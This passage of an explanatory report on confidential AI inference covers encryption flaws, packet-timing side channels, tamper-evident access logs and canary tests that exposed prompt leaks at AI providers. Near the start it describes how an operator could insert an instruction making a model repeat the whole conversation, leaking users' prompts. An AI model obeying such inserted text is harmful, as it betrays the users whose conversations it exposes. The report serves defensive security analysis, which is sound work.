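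The security researcher who reported the weakness, known as KTibow, argued that it exposed prompts as well as answers. In a post on 25 November, KTibow said that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat everything earlier in the conversation, so that the answer would contain the user's own words. If KTibow is right, hiding the reply key would not be enough. The client would also have to protect the whole conversation as one unit, so that the TEE rejects any request to which someone has added a message.

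Miller describes an interception that an insider could have carried out, not one known to have happened. Still, the weakness contradicts the central claim of an end-to-end encrypted service. The message format came from NEAR AI, and Phala kept it for older clients, so any service that still accepts it, not only Venice, may have the same weakness.

Four volunteer reviews since March had missed the weakness. One was by Miller himself and two were by Juraj Bednar, whose description of Venice's chain of attestations the last section drew on. Miller notes that all four looked at the same code. Four independent reviews, each with an even chance of spotting a flaw, would all miss it only one time in 16. But reviewers who read the same files with the same question in mind tend to miss the same things, so the fourth review may add very little to the first. A reviewer who starts from the network messages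 and asks who could change each part has a better chance of finding this kind of gap.

### What message sizes and timing reveal

Even a faultless TEE has to send its answers over a network. Chatbots usually stream an answer a few tokens at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the pauses between packets. The operator, the internet provider and anyone else along the route can observe both. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tested how much such an observer could learn.

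Researchers trained classifiers to recognise conversations about one sensitive topic, money laundering, from packet sizes and timing alone, and tested them on 28 language models from major providers. For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of money-laundering conversations a classifier found with the share of the conversations it flagged that were about money laundering.

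A classifier that scores well on a balanced test can still produce mostly false alarms when the topic is rare, so McDonald and Bar Or also considered a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For many models, every conversation the classifier flagged was about money laundering, and it found between 5% and 20% of the conversations on that topic. At those rates, an observer who monitored ten million unrelated conversations and 1,000 about money laundering would identify 50 to 200 of the 1,000 with no false alarms. The observer would miss most conversations on the topic, but a single detection could still endanger a dissident.

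The attack identifies topics that the observer has chosen and trained for in advance. It doesn't recover the text, so it would be of little use to someone who wanted to copy an unpublished proof or a company's source code. But it violates noninterference, the rule that an observer's view should not depend on the secret at all, and it would leave no trace in an access log.

Providers can pad packets with random data, send several tokens together or insert dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that each of these made the attack less accurate but none stopped it completely. After they notified the companies, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text of varying length to streamed responses, and Microsoft judged that this made the attack no longer a practical risk on its own service. Confidential services need the same defence, because a TEE does not hide the length of packets.

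### Smaller trusted code, audits and bounties

The NEAR AI case suggests keeping plaintext away from the program that serves the model. Shi and colleagues built a system called GIFT that does this. The software on the CPU routes data but rarely needs to read it, so GIFT gives each user a separate encryption key, and vLLM handles only ciphertext. A small program called the monitor decrypts the data just before it enters the GPU and encrypts the results before they leave. If vLLM misreports whose data it is passing on, the monitor uses the wrong key and the decryption fails.

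The monitor also has to prevent the GPU from mixing Alice's data with Bob's. Labelling every byte and checking every instruction would make the GPU far too slow. However, a model uses a limited set of GPU programs, called kernels, with few branches, so GIFT can analyse each kernel in advance and derive a rule for how ownership of the output follows from ownership of the input. While the service runs, the monitor allows only kernels it has registered, applies these rules on the CPU, and records who owns each stretch of GPU memory. If a step would combine two users' private data, the monitor can detect it without slowing the kernel down.

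The basic version relies on a trustworthy operating system and hypervisor. A second version, GIFT-CC, puts the monitor in a TEE and so also protects against the provider's administrators. Shi and colleagues report that the basic version reduced throughput by at most 5% and GIFT-CC by up to 7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding, where a method that needs less compute guesses several tokens ahead. These slowdowns are close to those of confidential computing alone, and are probably acceptable for a service that sells privacy.

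GIFT's monitor has 5,600 lines of code, about 4% of the size of vLLM, so a reviewer could realistically read all of it. The design by Anthropic and Irregular uses the same idea in its loader, the small program that is the only one to decrypt prompts and weights. If NEAR AI's server had worked this way, an intruder who took over SGLang should have found only ciphertext. But GIFT is a research system for vLLM and one other serving program, and it needs the user's device to turn the prompt into tokens. It would not have protected NEAR AI's older agents, which ran outside any TEE. Shi and colleagues also exclude side channels such as packet timing, so GIFT does not address Whisper Leak.

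Even a smaller codebase needs review, and paid reviewers have found many problems. Meta built a system to run AI features on WhatsApp messages using AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it, and *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy guarantees. Meta has money and experienced security engineers, so smaller providers that have had no such audit probably have similar undiscovered problems.

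Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these smaller services, a 2025 review by the firm zkSecurity of dstack, a common foundation for NEAR AI's and Phala's systems and therefore for Venice's encrypted tier. He also knows of no private inference provider among them with a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay for reported flaws) that covers this software. Apple has one for Private Cloud Compute. Unpaid volunteers found the missing password at NEAR AI and the bypass mode at Phala, but neither company had removed the danger by the time an intruder arrived. A bounty would give more people a reason to look for flaws and oblige the provider to have someone on duty to read the reports.

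## How access logs are made hard to alter

After the break-in at NEAR AI, customers needed a record of which prompts the intruder had read. But an intruder with that much control, or a dishonest administrator, can often edit the records. If someone outside the machine has kept a little information about the log's earlier state, cryptography can expose a deleted entry, although it can't prevent the deletion.

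### What an entry has to contain

Suppose an engineer at an AI company opens a customer's conversation to investigate a fault. An auditor who later relies on the log as evidence needs six facts about that access.

| Fact | Example | What the auditor couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Engineer 4471, using software agent 12 | Whom to question |
| Object | Conversation 88213 | Whose data it was |
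| Action | Read, 14 kilobytes | Whether someone viewed, changed or deleted it |
| Time | 3 September, 14:02:31 UTC | Whether the access came before or after another event |
| Authority | Support role until 16:00, approved by engineer 2093 | Whether the company's rules allowed it |
| Reason | Fault report 5120 | Whether the engineer had any need to look |

Each log entry should identify one person or program. If an agent reads a conversation under an engineer's account and the entry lists only the engineer, nobody can tell later whether a human read it. Authority and reason are separate facts because someone with a valid support role can still open a conversation out of curiosity. An auditor can catch this only by checking the recorded reason against something outside the log, such as a fault report the customer filed.

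A log entry should identify the data that was accessed without copying it, because otherwise anyone who can read the log could also read prompts. The entry should also record how much data was read. This matters most for model weights, since reading a few bytes to check a file's format would otherwise look the same as copying the whole file.

### Where to write the log, and who should run it

Like a run-time monitor, the software that writes the log must handle every access, and the people whose access it records must be unable to tamper with it. If the company's support tool writes the entries, an engineer who logs in to the database directly leaves no entry. If the database writes them, the engineer can still restore a backup on another machine and read the data there. The key management service is often a better place to write the log, because nobody can read an encrypted copy, including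 a backup, without a key from it. But one key may open thousands of conversations, so the entry shows only that somebody obtained the key, not which conversations they read.

The simplest protection against tampering is to send each entry immediately to a machine that the people being logged don't administer. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that a fast, reliable and permanent connection to such a machine would make their scheme unnecessary. They also recall that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose, since an intruder on the network can't erase a printout.

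An outsider may not be satisfied with an access log that a separate team in the same company runs, because that team answers to the same managers as the people whose access it logs. Cryptographic logs reduce how much the outsider has to take on trust.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. If Xᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the value after entry i is

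Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ).

A TEE's measurement is the same kind of chain, so the toy rule used earlier (multiply the running value by 7, add the new hash, keep the last three digits) also illustrates a log. Four entries with the hashes 120, 305, 444 and 081 give the running values 120, 145, 459 and 294. If an administrator deletes the third entry, the values become 120, 145 and 096. An auditor who wrote down 294 after the fourth entry can see that the log has changed.

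Detecting changes to a hash-chained log depends entirely on the auditor's record of an earlier hash value. Anyone can compute a hash, so an administrator who alters an entry can recalculate every later value and produce a new, internally consistent chain. The administrator can also delete the last hundred entries and leave a valid, shorter chain. If the auditor collects the latest value once a day, the administrator has up to a day to rewrite recent entries without being detected.

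Chains are also slow to check. To show that an old entry belongs to the current chain, the company has to supply a hash for every entry since. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach calculated that for a random entry in a log of 80 million, this takes an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB. Their hash tree needed about 3 KB.

### Replacing and erasing keys

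Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for a machine that can contact a trusted machine only occasionally and that an intruder may capture in the meantime. (Bruce Schneier is not the Schneider whose theory of monitors appeared earlier.) It adds secret keys to the hash chain. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that only someone with the right secret key can compute. The logging machine and the trusted machine both start with a secret key A₀. For entry number j, which has data Dⱼ and a type label Wⱼ, the logging machine takes these steps:

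1. It derives an encryption key, Kⱼ = H("Encryption Key", Wⱼ, Aⱼ), and encrypts Dⱼ with it to get Eⱼ.
2. It extends the hash chain: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Eⱼ, Wⱼ).
3. It computes the tag Zⱼ, which is the MAC of Yⱼ under the key Aⱼ.
4. It stores Wⱼ, Eⱼ, Yⱼ and Zⱼ as the log entry.
5. It calculates the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ), and permanently erases Aⱼ and Kⱼ.

Suppose an intruder takes over just after entry 500 and wants to remove entry 300, which recorded an earlier attempt to break in. The intruder finds A₅₀₁ in memory. Removing entry 300 changes the chain value of every later entry, so those entries need new tags, which require the erased keys from A₃₀₀ onwards. The intruder can't recover these keys from A₅₀₁ because the hash can't be run backwards. The intruder could instead cut the log off after entry 299, but the scheme ends every log with a closing record, and a valid one in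 that position would need A₃₀₀. The trusted machine can calculate all the keys from A₀, so it discovers the damage when it next receives the log.

Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, gave formal definitions and security proofs for this kind of protection, and applied it to access logs on machines that intruders might break into. At the centre of their work is a generator G that turns a secret state S into an output key and a new state:

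(Kᵢ, Sᵢ) = G(Sᵢ₋₁).

The machine then erases the old state. Someone who steals Sᵢ can calculate all the later keys but learns nothing useful about the earlier ones. Cryptographers call this forward security.

Forward security doesn't protect anything the machine writes after the takeover, because the intruder then decides what goes into the log. The last entry before the takeover may also be at risk if the intruder arrives before the machine has replaced its key. Schneier and Kelsey therefore advise basing the interval between contacts with the trusted machine on how often one expects a break-in.

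The scheme gives little protection to a customer who distrusts the AI company itself. The company runs the logging machine from the start, so it can keep a copy of A₀ instead of erasing it and later rewrite the whole log with valid tags. Forward security protects the company's records from people who gain control of the machine later, such as an outside intruder or an engineer who obtains administrator rights.

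The encryption is still useful for audits. The chain covers the encrypted data, so an auditor can check the order of the entries without reading them. The trusted machine can then give the auditor keys for only certain types of entry. In a log of access to prompts, this could let an auditor see the engineers' actions without seeing customers' names.

### Hash trees and short proofs

Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever runs the log may be dishonest from the first entry. Their design arranges the hashes in a tree, so that checking one entry doesn't require all the others. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses nearly the same tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the hash of an entry d as H(0 ‖ d) and the hash of a pair of neighbouring branches as H(1 ‖ left ‖ right). The leading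 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

With eight entries, d0 to d7, the tree looks like this. The hash h45 covers entries 4 and 5, and h47 covers entries 4 to 7.

```
                     root
               /              \
           h03                  h47
          /    \               /    \
       h01      h23         h45      h67
       /  \     /  \        /  \     /  \
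     h0   h1  h2   h3     h4   h5  h6   h7
     |    |   |    |      |    |   |    |
     d0   d1  d2   d3     d4   d5  d6   d7
```

The company signs the root together with the number of entries, and gives both to anyone who may want to check the log. Suppose a customer has the root and a copy of entry d5. The company proves that d5 is in the log by sending three hashes, h4, h67 and h03. The customer then calculates:

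1. H(0 ‖ d5), which gives h5
2. H(1 ‖ h4 ‖ h5), which gives h45
3. H(1 ‖ h45 ‖ h67), which gives h47
4. H(1 ‖ h03 ‖ h47), which should equal the root

If the company had altered d5 after signing the root, the last result would not match it. This check is called an inclusion proof, and it needs one hash for each level of the tree. Doubling the log adds only one level, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

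A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown since an earlier root. Suppose an auditor kept the root from when the log had six entries, H(1 ‖ h03 ‖ h45). The company sends h03, h45 and h67. The auditor recalculates the old root from the first two hashes and calculates the new root, H(1 ‖ h03 ‖ H(1 ‖ h45 ‖ h67)), from all three. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both versions. A proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

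Suppose the company deletes d2, which recorded an engineer reading a customer's conversation. If it rebuilds the tree without d2, the later entries move up one place and h03 changes. The company can't find hashes that produce both the old root and the new one, so it can't give an auditor a consistency proof. It could instead delete d2 but leave its hash, h2, in the tree. The consistency proof would succeed, but if an auditor asked for d2, the company could produce neither the entry nor a substitute, because finding another entry with the same hash is infeasible.

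These methods work only if someone requests the proofs. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors can save effort by checking a random selection of roots. If they check one root in ten, and each deletion contradicts only one root, a company that deletes entries once has a 90% chance of escaping detection, while a company that does so on 50 occasions has about a 0.5% chance. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing repeated snooping than a single theft of model weights.

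A customer usually wants to find every entry about their own data, without knowing in advance which entries exist. Crosby and Wallach handle this by adding labels, such as account numbers, to the tree. Each branch carries the combined labels of the entries below it, and the hashes cover the labels as well. When a customer asks about an account, the company returns the matching entries, plus a hash and labels for each branch without a match. The customer can then check that the company hasn't left out any matching branch. A log like this could have given Buckmaster every logged access to his Codex account and proof that no logged access was missing, provided the software that wrote the entries had labeled them correctly.

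Labels also let a company delete old entries under an agreed rule, for example after two years, and prove that it deleted no others. The prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine made the signatures. That is more than enough to record employees opening conversations, but recording every program's read of every prompt at a large chatbot company might need many such machines.

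### Two versions of the log

A company could keep two trees, showing a regulator the full log and a customer a version without the entry showing that an engineer read her conversation. As long as the company only adds entries to each tree, every proof that the regulator or the customer requests will succeed. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log can do this, and conclude that users have to trust each log unless another mechanism, which their specification leaves out, exposes the difference.

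Crosby and Wallach propose that customers pass the signed roots they receive to auditors, who compare them. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the company kept two logs. If the numbers of entries differ, the auditor asks for a consistency proof, which the company can't supply if the roots come from different logs. This works only if at least one auditor is honest. The company could also publish each root where everyone can see it, such as in a newspaper.

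A witness is an independent organisation that does this comparison routinely. It keeps the last root it saw and requires a consistency proof before it signs the next one. A customer's software accepts a root only if at least k of the n witnesses have signed it. To maintain two conflicting logs, the company needs k signatures on each, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses, the company would have to corrupt three if the software requires four signatures, but only one if it requires three.

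Schneier and Kelsey describe a simpler arrangement, in which each machine regularly records the other machines' latest chain values in its own log. An intruder who rewrites one machine's history then has to alter the other machines' logs too.

Witnesses see only hashes, so they don't learn whose conversation an engineer opened. However, someone who obtains the hash of a short, predictable entry could work out its contents by hashing every plausible entry until one matches. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing prevents this. Even when the witnesses are honest and everyone sees the same log, it may lack an entry for an access that took place.

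### What cloud customers can get today

The large cloud hosts already offer their customers records of access by the host's staff, or a say in whether to allow it. These customers include AI companies that rent servers and businesses that use a model through the host's platform. Someone who uses an AI company's chatbot is not the host's customer, and these products don't record when the AI company's own employees read that person's chats.

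Google's Access Transparency creates a log entry when Google staff access content that a customer uploaded to a supported service. The sample entry in *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* gives the employee's job title and employer, the country of their office, the country they were in, the product and the support case number. For Gmail, Google Docs and similar services, entries include the affected resource, the action, the time, the reason and staff details such as office location, according to *Access Transparency log events*. A customer can't determine from job titles and locations whether ten entries refer to one engineer or to ten. The reason is more useful, because the customer can check whether a cited support case exists. Google's *Overview of Access Transparency* states that staff need a valid justification for all privileged access to customer data.

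Access Approval goes further by requiring the customer's permission beforehand. Microsoft's equivalent is Customer Lockbox. In the version for its Azure cloud, which covers Azure's OpenAI service, an engineer who needs customer data must pass an internal check before the request goes to the customer. Microsoft refuses access if the customer doesn't respond within four days. The version for Microsoft 365 covers conversations with the Copilot assistant. Microsoft says that requests in this version expire after 12 hours and approvals last at most four hours.

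Google's *Access Transparency exclusions* and the corresponding Microsoft pages list the cases in which the customer gets no entry or no request.

| Product | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|
| Google Access Transparency | The law forbids Google to tell the customer; the customer's own settings gave the employee access (a separate log can record this); the query doesn't target customer data; the content is a public identifier or a resource name; the access comes from Google's standard automated systems |
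| Google Access Approval | The same, and Google may approve a request automatically during an urgent outage |
| Microsoft Customer Lockbox for Azure | Emergencies, including investigations of security or abuse incidents; accidental exposure during troubleshooting; legal demands from outside |
| Microsoft Customer Lockbox for Microsoft 365 | Demands from law enforcement and other third parties |

Google's Access Transparency log leaves out access by automated systems, an exception that matters most for AI. Google requires several parties to review the code for these systems for security and privacy before it runs, which reduces the risk of a rogue program. But a reviewed program can read a customer's prompts without leaving an entry, so an empty log doesn't show that no software read them. Google's *Supported services* also says that some staff access to data in Vertex AI, Google's platform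 for AI models, isn't logged.

Google's *Overview of Access Approval* says that automatic approvals still appear in the log, labeled as automatic, and that Google turns them off for customers under certain European and partner-run arrangements. Other customers can require approvals to be signed with a key they manage, and can combine this with the Key Access Justifications service. That makes the customer's permission harder to bypass than one given by clicking "approve".

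Microsoft's exceptions leave it more discretion, because the company decides what counts as an emergency. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst's site, notes that Microsoft admits access can bypass Lockbox in emergencies or for legal reasons. When an approved engineer acts, the Microsoft 365 log records the time, IP address and action, but it gives the user as "Microsoft Operator" and leaves the item field empty. The customer has to ask Microsoft who the engineer was and what they opened.

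AWS's CloudTrail records requests within the customer's own AWS account, so an AI company can use it to check on its own engineers. By default, it doesn't record reads of individual stored files, so the company has to turn that on to see who fetched a file of weights. If the company also turns on integrity validation, CloudTrail produces a signed digest every hour. Each digest contains a hash of each log file from that hour and the signature of the previous digest, which links the digests in a chain. If an engineer edits or deletes a log file, validation fails. An outsider who receives the files can also check the signatures, which the AI company can't forge because AWS holds the signing key. This makes the files better evidence than a log the AI company signs itself, unless the outsider also suspects AWS.

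## Whether a clean log shows that no one looked

Hash trees and witnesses make it hard to delete a log entry unnoticed, but they protect only entries that were recorded in the first place. Suppose an engineer reads nine conversations and the logging software records eight of them. The company can prove that the log contains all eight entries and has only been added to, and every witness will sign it, but neither the proofs nor the signatures will reveal that the engineer read a ninth conversation.

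### Reads that leave no entry

An access log usually covers one way of reaching the data, such as the company's support tool or its main database. The table lists some other ways, which such a log would not record.

| Way to the data | Why the log has no useful entry | Other record that might reveal the access |
|---|---|---|
| Backup or other copy | The log covers the original, and the reader opens the copy somewhere else | Storage records of who restored or downloaded the copy |
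| Debugging tool | The tool reads a running program's memory and requests nothing from the database | Login records for that server |
| Memory dump | When a program crashes, the computer may save its memory, including prompts, to an ordinary file | Records of who opened the crash files |
| Administrator above the logging layer | Someone who controls the operating system or hypervisor can copy the machine's memory or stop the logging program | The hypervisor's own log, if a separate team keeps it |
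| Bulk job | A single entry covers a program that read millions of conversations | The program's code and output files |
| Intermediary | A router or reseller handles the same prompt and keeps its own logs | Only the intermediary's records |

Even a perfect access log at one company does not cover copies of its data held elsewhere, and those copies can spread widely. Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 petabytes of AI training data for secrets* describes a working AWS key, linked to a Brazilian lending company, that someone had pasted into a chatbot along with some code. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and in about 18 mirrors of it, all outside the reach of the original chatbot's log.

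More detailed access logs wouldn't show whether someone had used a bulk job to copy a customer's data. Suppose a program scans two million conversations every night for signs of abuse, and the log records each run as one event. If an engineer adds a line that saves one customer's conversations to a separate file, the entry for the next run looks the same as all the others. The company could log each conversation separately, creating two million entries a night, but those entries still wouldn't show what the program did with the text. An auditor would have to examine the program and the files it produced.

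### Testing a log for gaps

The most direct test is to access some data and see whether the access appears in the log. To avoid exposing customer data, an auditor creates decoy conversations and asks people with real staff privileges to open them at unpredictable times. The team that runs the log must not know which accesses are tests, or it could add missing entries by hand.

The auditor needs to separate the results by method of access. Suppose the auditor arranges 60 test reads: 30 through the support tool, 20 by logging in to the database directly and 10 from a restored backup. The log contains every read made through the tool or by direct login, but only two of the ten from the backup. That is 52 of 60 overall, or 87%. But an insider who knows about the gap will use a backup, and then has an 80% chance of leaving no entry. For a suspect who could restore backups, the earlier clean-log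 calculation should therefore use 20% as the share of reads logged, and at that rate a clean log barely lowers the probability of an access.

If every test read appears in the log, the auditor can calculate how large the remaining gap might be. Let q be the share of accesses that the log misses. If the tests are independent, the probability that all n of them appear is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

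(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 60 successful tests, the log could be missing up to about 5% of accesses of the kinds tested. The calculation gives no bound for a method of access that the auditor didn't think of.

A successful test also doesn't show that logging was on at other times. A company can have the logging program write a numbered entry every minute, even when nobody reads anything. Missing entries would then reveal that somebody had turned off the log, though not what they read in the meantime.

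Another test compares the log with records that other people keep. Storage systems and network equipment count how much data they send. If the conversation database sent 40 GB to staff computers in a week, and the log entries add up to 3 GB, 37 GB left the database without an entry. The comparison is much better at finding a large copy than a small read, because rounding the totals would hide a single 14-kilobyte conversation. Records of released decryption keys allow a similar comparison.

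Auditors also check samples, and what they can find depends on where the sample comes from. An auditor who picks 25 log entries and asks for the reason behind each may find an engineer who had no good reason for access, but can't find a missing entry. To look for missing entries, the auditor has to start outside the log, for instance with 25 fault reports that engineers could have resolved only by reading a conversation, and check that each has a matching entry. Accountants likewise trace receipts to the ledger to find payments that nobody recorded. However, this method mostly tests whether the log records access by honest staff, because there is no fault report to start from when someone reads a conversation out of curiosity.

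### What a SOC 2 report certifies

Customers who ask an AI company for evidence about its controls often receive a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm prepares using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report assesses the design of the company's controls on a particular date. A Type II report also assesses whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. EY's report on Apple's servers was a SOC 3, a shorter public version without the list of tests.

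A Type II report is useful evidence that a company follows its own rules. The auditor may have checked, for example, that the company closed former employees' accounts promptly and that managers approved requests for access. The auditor's opinion gives "reasonable assurance" that the controls worked well enough to meet the company's commitments, but it doesn't certify that nobody read a customer's data.

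It doesn't certify that the access log is complete either. Suppose one control requires a manager to review the log every month. The control passes if the auditor finds evidence that the reviews took place. A backup that bypasses the log doesn't change this result unless another control covers backups. For a daily control, an auditor may examine about 25 occasions. By the exact version of the formula above, 25 successes in a random sample are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

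The company also chooses which systems the report covers. Every SOC 2 report includes security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional, and the company may exclude the controls of subcontractors such as its cloud host. An AI reseller could therefore have an excellent report that covers none of the machines that run the model. A customer should check the system description, the excluded subcontractors and any failed tests, and ask whether the auditor tested the log from outside.

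### Two million prompts with planted secrets

All these tests need the company's cooperation, but a customer can plant a canary (a unique fake secret) without asking anyone. Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes a common type. The owner leaves a decoy AWS key in a code repository or on a disk and receives an email when somebody uses it. The software company Grafana discovered a breach this way. A canary can also test a log. If somebody uses a key that appeared in only one prompt, and the AI provider's log shows no access to that prompt, the log is incomplete.

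Dragos, the security firm whose experiment led OpenRouter to drop three providers, did this on a large scale between July and November 2026 and published the results on 19 November. A team led by Dragos's chief research officer, HD Moore, sent nearly two million prompts containing canaries to AI services. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt contained a one-time web address, a fake login and a real AWS key for an empty account. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider, so any use of a secret could be traced to the prompt it came from.

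Dragos found signs that intruders had compromised at least three companies that host AI models. In the worst of these cases, the intruders stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. They searched for stored files and passwords, tried to activate AI models at the account owner's expense and added their own users so they could return. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, and Dragos concluded that the intruders had almost certainly copied those too. Under30CEO reports that none of the three companies knew of its breach until Dragos told it. If so, they had not detected the breaches from any logs they kept.

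Other leaks required no break-in. Several resellers on a marketplace for AI services could use its standard logging features to read and keep customers' prompts, and people with access to those logs later tried the planted credentials. Researchers from two University of California campuses and the security firm Fuzzland had published a similar finding in April. Coin Insider's *Researchers flag AI routers that can drain wallets* reports that some of the routers the researchers tested used canary credentials, and one used a planted key to take cryptocurrency.

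Privacy settings did not prevent leaks at one Chinese AI developer. The developer's systems opened the planted links in more than half of the requests that Dragos sent its models between July and October. Among requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to keep prompts after processing, the share was about two-thirds. Moore later told Reuters that the developer was MiniMax, a company listed in Hong Kong.

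### Finding the leak by changing the route

A prompt may pass through several companies before it reaches a model, so a stolen secret doesn't by itself show which of them leaked it. Dragos used error messages and requests for images to map about 2,000 routes, and Under30CEO reports that hundreds of them included a system the researchers could not identify. A customer who doesn't know every company that handles a prompt can't ask all of them for access logs.

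To find the source of a leak, Moore sent the same request to the same model by different routes, with a different secret on each. If the only secrets used are those that passed through one reseller, that reseller is the likely source. If secrets sent through many resellers to one host are used, the host is suspect.

*Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, describes links sent to MiniMax's models through different companies. When those companies forwarded the requests to MiniMax's own cloud, somebody repeatedly opened the links two to three days later from an internet connection in Singapore. Nobody opened the links sent through companies that ran the models on their own machines. The model and the resellers were therefore unlikely to be the cause.

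This comparison needs few requests because the leak was so frequent. If another host leaked at the same rate, with at least half of its links later opened, the probability that ten links sent there would all stay unopened would be at most 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

Moore could sometimes locate a leak within a single provider too. Some of the stolen keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so he concluded that the intruders were copying data where requests entered the provider's systems. An access log on the machines that run the model would not have recorded this theft, because the rejected requests never reached those machines.

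### The providers' explanations

OpenRouter announced its response on 22 November. It dropped the three providers and, partly as a precaution, withdrew the ZDR label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's service for one model. It also said that Dragos's findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, although ENTER.CO lists them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. All three have disclosed incidents, and Phala's was the break-in to a server in bypass mode.

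In an incident at Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a password for one of the company's code repositories. An outsider used it to download copies of sampled prompts that the company had stored in June and July. The samples came from requests to three models, but a log of access to the servers running those models would not have shown the download.

Between 28 May and 11 November, a routing mistake at Novita sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax's own service. OpenRouter's *Providers*, an undated list that still includes Novita, gives Novita a ZDR label but does not give MiniMax one. A customer who chose Novita for its ZDR promise could therefore have had prompts sent to a company whose service lacked the label. Cybernews quoted Moore as saying that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". Nobody had to break into Novita, so its access logs could have been clean the whole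 time.

Atlas Cloud, an American reseller, had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to avoid processing customers' data in China. It said its own investigation also found that somebody had opened the links after the prompts reached MiniMax. It stopped forwarding requests there and told customers who had used any of three MiniMax models to treat any secrets in their prompts as exposed. 송 reports in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (2026) that OpenRouter also emailed users to warn that third parties might have read their prompts to MiniMax's models and the responses.

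MiniMax gave a more innocent explanation. It said its security system collected and stored web links from messages that arrived through other companies, and automatically opened some of the links to check for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the links and had stopped the practice. It also said it had found no evidence, in the requests it examined, that conversations had reached third parties.

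This is a plausible explanation for the visits from Singapore, because many security systems open links automatically. It also means that MiniMax's software kept part of some prompts for days, even when the customer had asked for no retention. But it doesn't explain why one planted link appeared weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. After the automatic visits stopped on 22 October, Moore also observed attempts to download private code repositories named in the prompts, which the explanation doesn't account for either. BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns* notes that MiniMax's statement didn't address the Feishu link or the download attempts, and that it is unclear who was behind the attempts or whether they obtained any code.

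### Drawing conclusions from canaries

Use of a canary is very strong evidence of exposure. Nobody could guess a long random key, so whoever used it must have obtained it from the prompt or from the researchers' own records. A leak of those records would probably have produced hits on every route, but the hits clustered at particular providers. Confirmed incidents at those providers make such a leak even less likely.

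A hit doesn't show whether a person read the rest of the prompt. An attempt to log in with a stolen key is good evidence of bad intent, but software may open a link for harmless reasons. Some AI models can browse the web and might open a link while answering. 송 reports that somebody opened the MiniMax test links 40 to 130 hours after Dragos sent them, far too late for a model answering the prompt.

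When nobody uses any of the canaries, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of misuse. With 3,000 independent prompts and no hits, the 95% upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no hits would be less than 5%. But at a service that handles ten million prompts a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 misused prompts a day.

The bound covers only misuse that would trigger the canary. If a share d of the people who improperly read a prompt would use the planted key, the upper bound on improper reading is 3/(nd). With n = 3,000 prompts and d = 0.1, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. Nobody knows d. A thief looking for passwords will probably try the key, but a curious employee won't. Careful thieves may also avoid common decoys, because an AWS key's identifier reveals which account it belongs to.

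Many break-ins are short, so the timing of the prompts matters as well. If a researcher sends all 3,000 in one afternoon, the lack of hits is little evidence about the following week. If Dragos had divided its prompts evenly among 2,000 routes over five months, each route would have received about seven a day. An intruder who spent one day on a route and tried one key in ten would have had a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of trying none of the seven keys sent that day. OpenRouter's plan to adopt Dragos's method for continuous testing should help, provided the test prompts look like ordinary traffic. Otherwise a dishonest provider could recognise them and handle only those prompts properly.

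Canaries are least useful against someone who wants a particular person's work. An insider looking for a mathematician's unpublished drafts has no reason to open decoys in other accounts. The mathematician could plant a fake key among the drafts, but a reader interested only in the mathematics would never use it.

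## Verifying non-access to model weights

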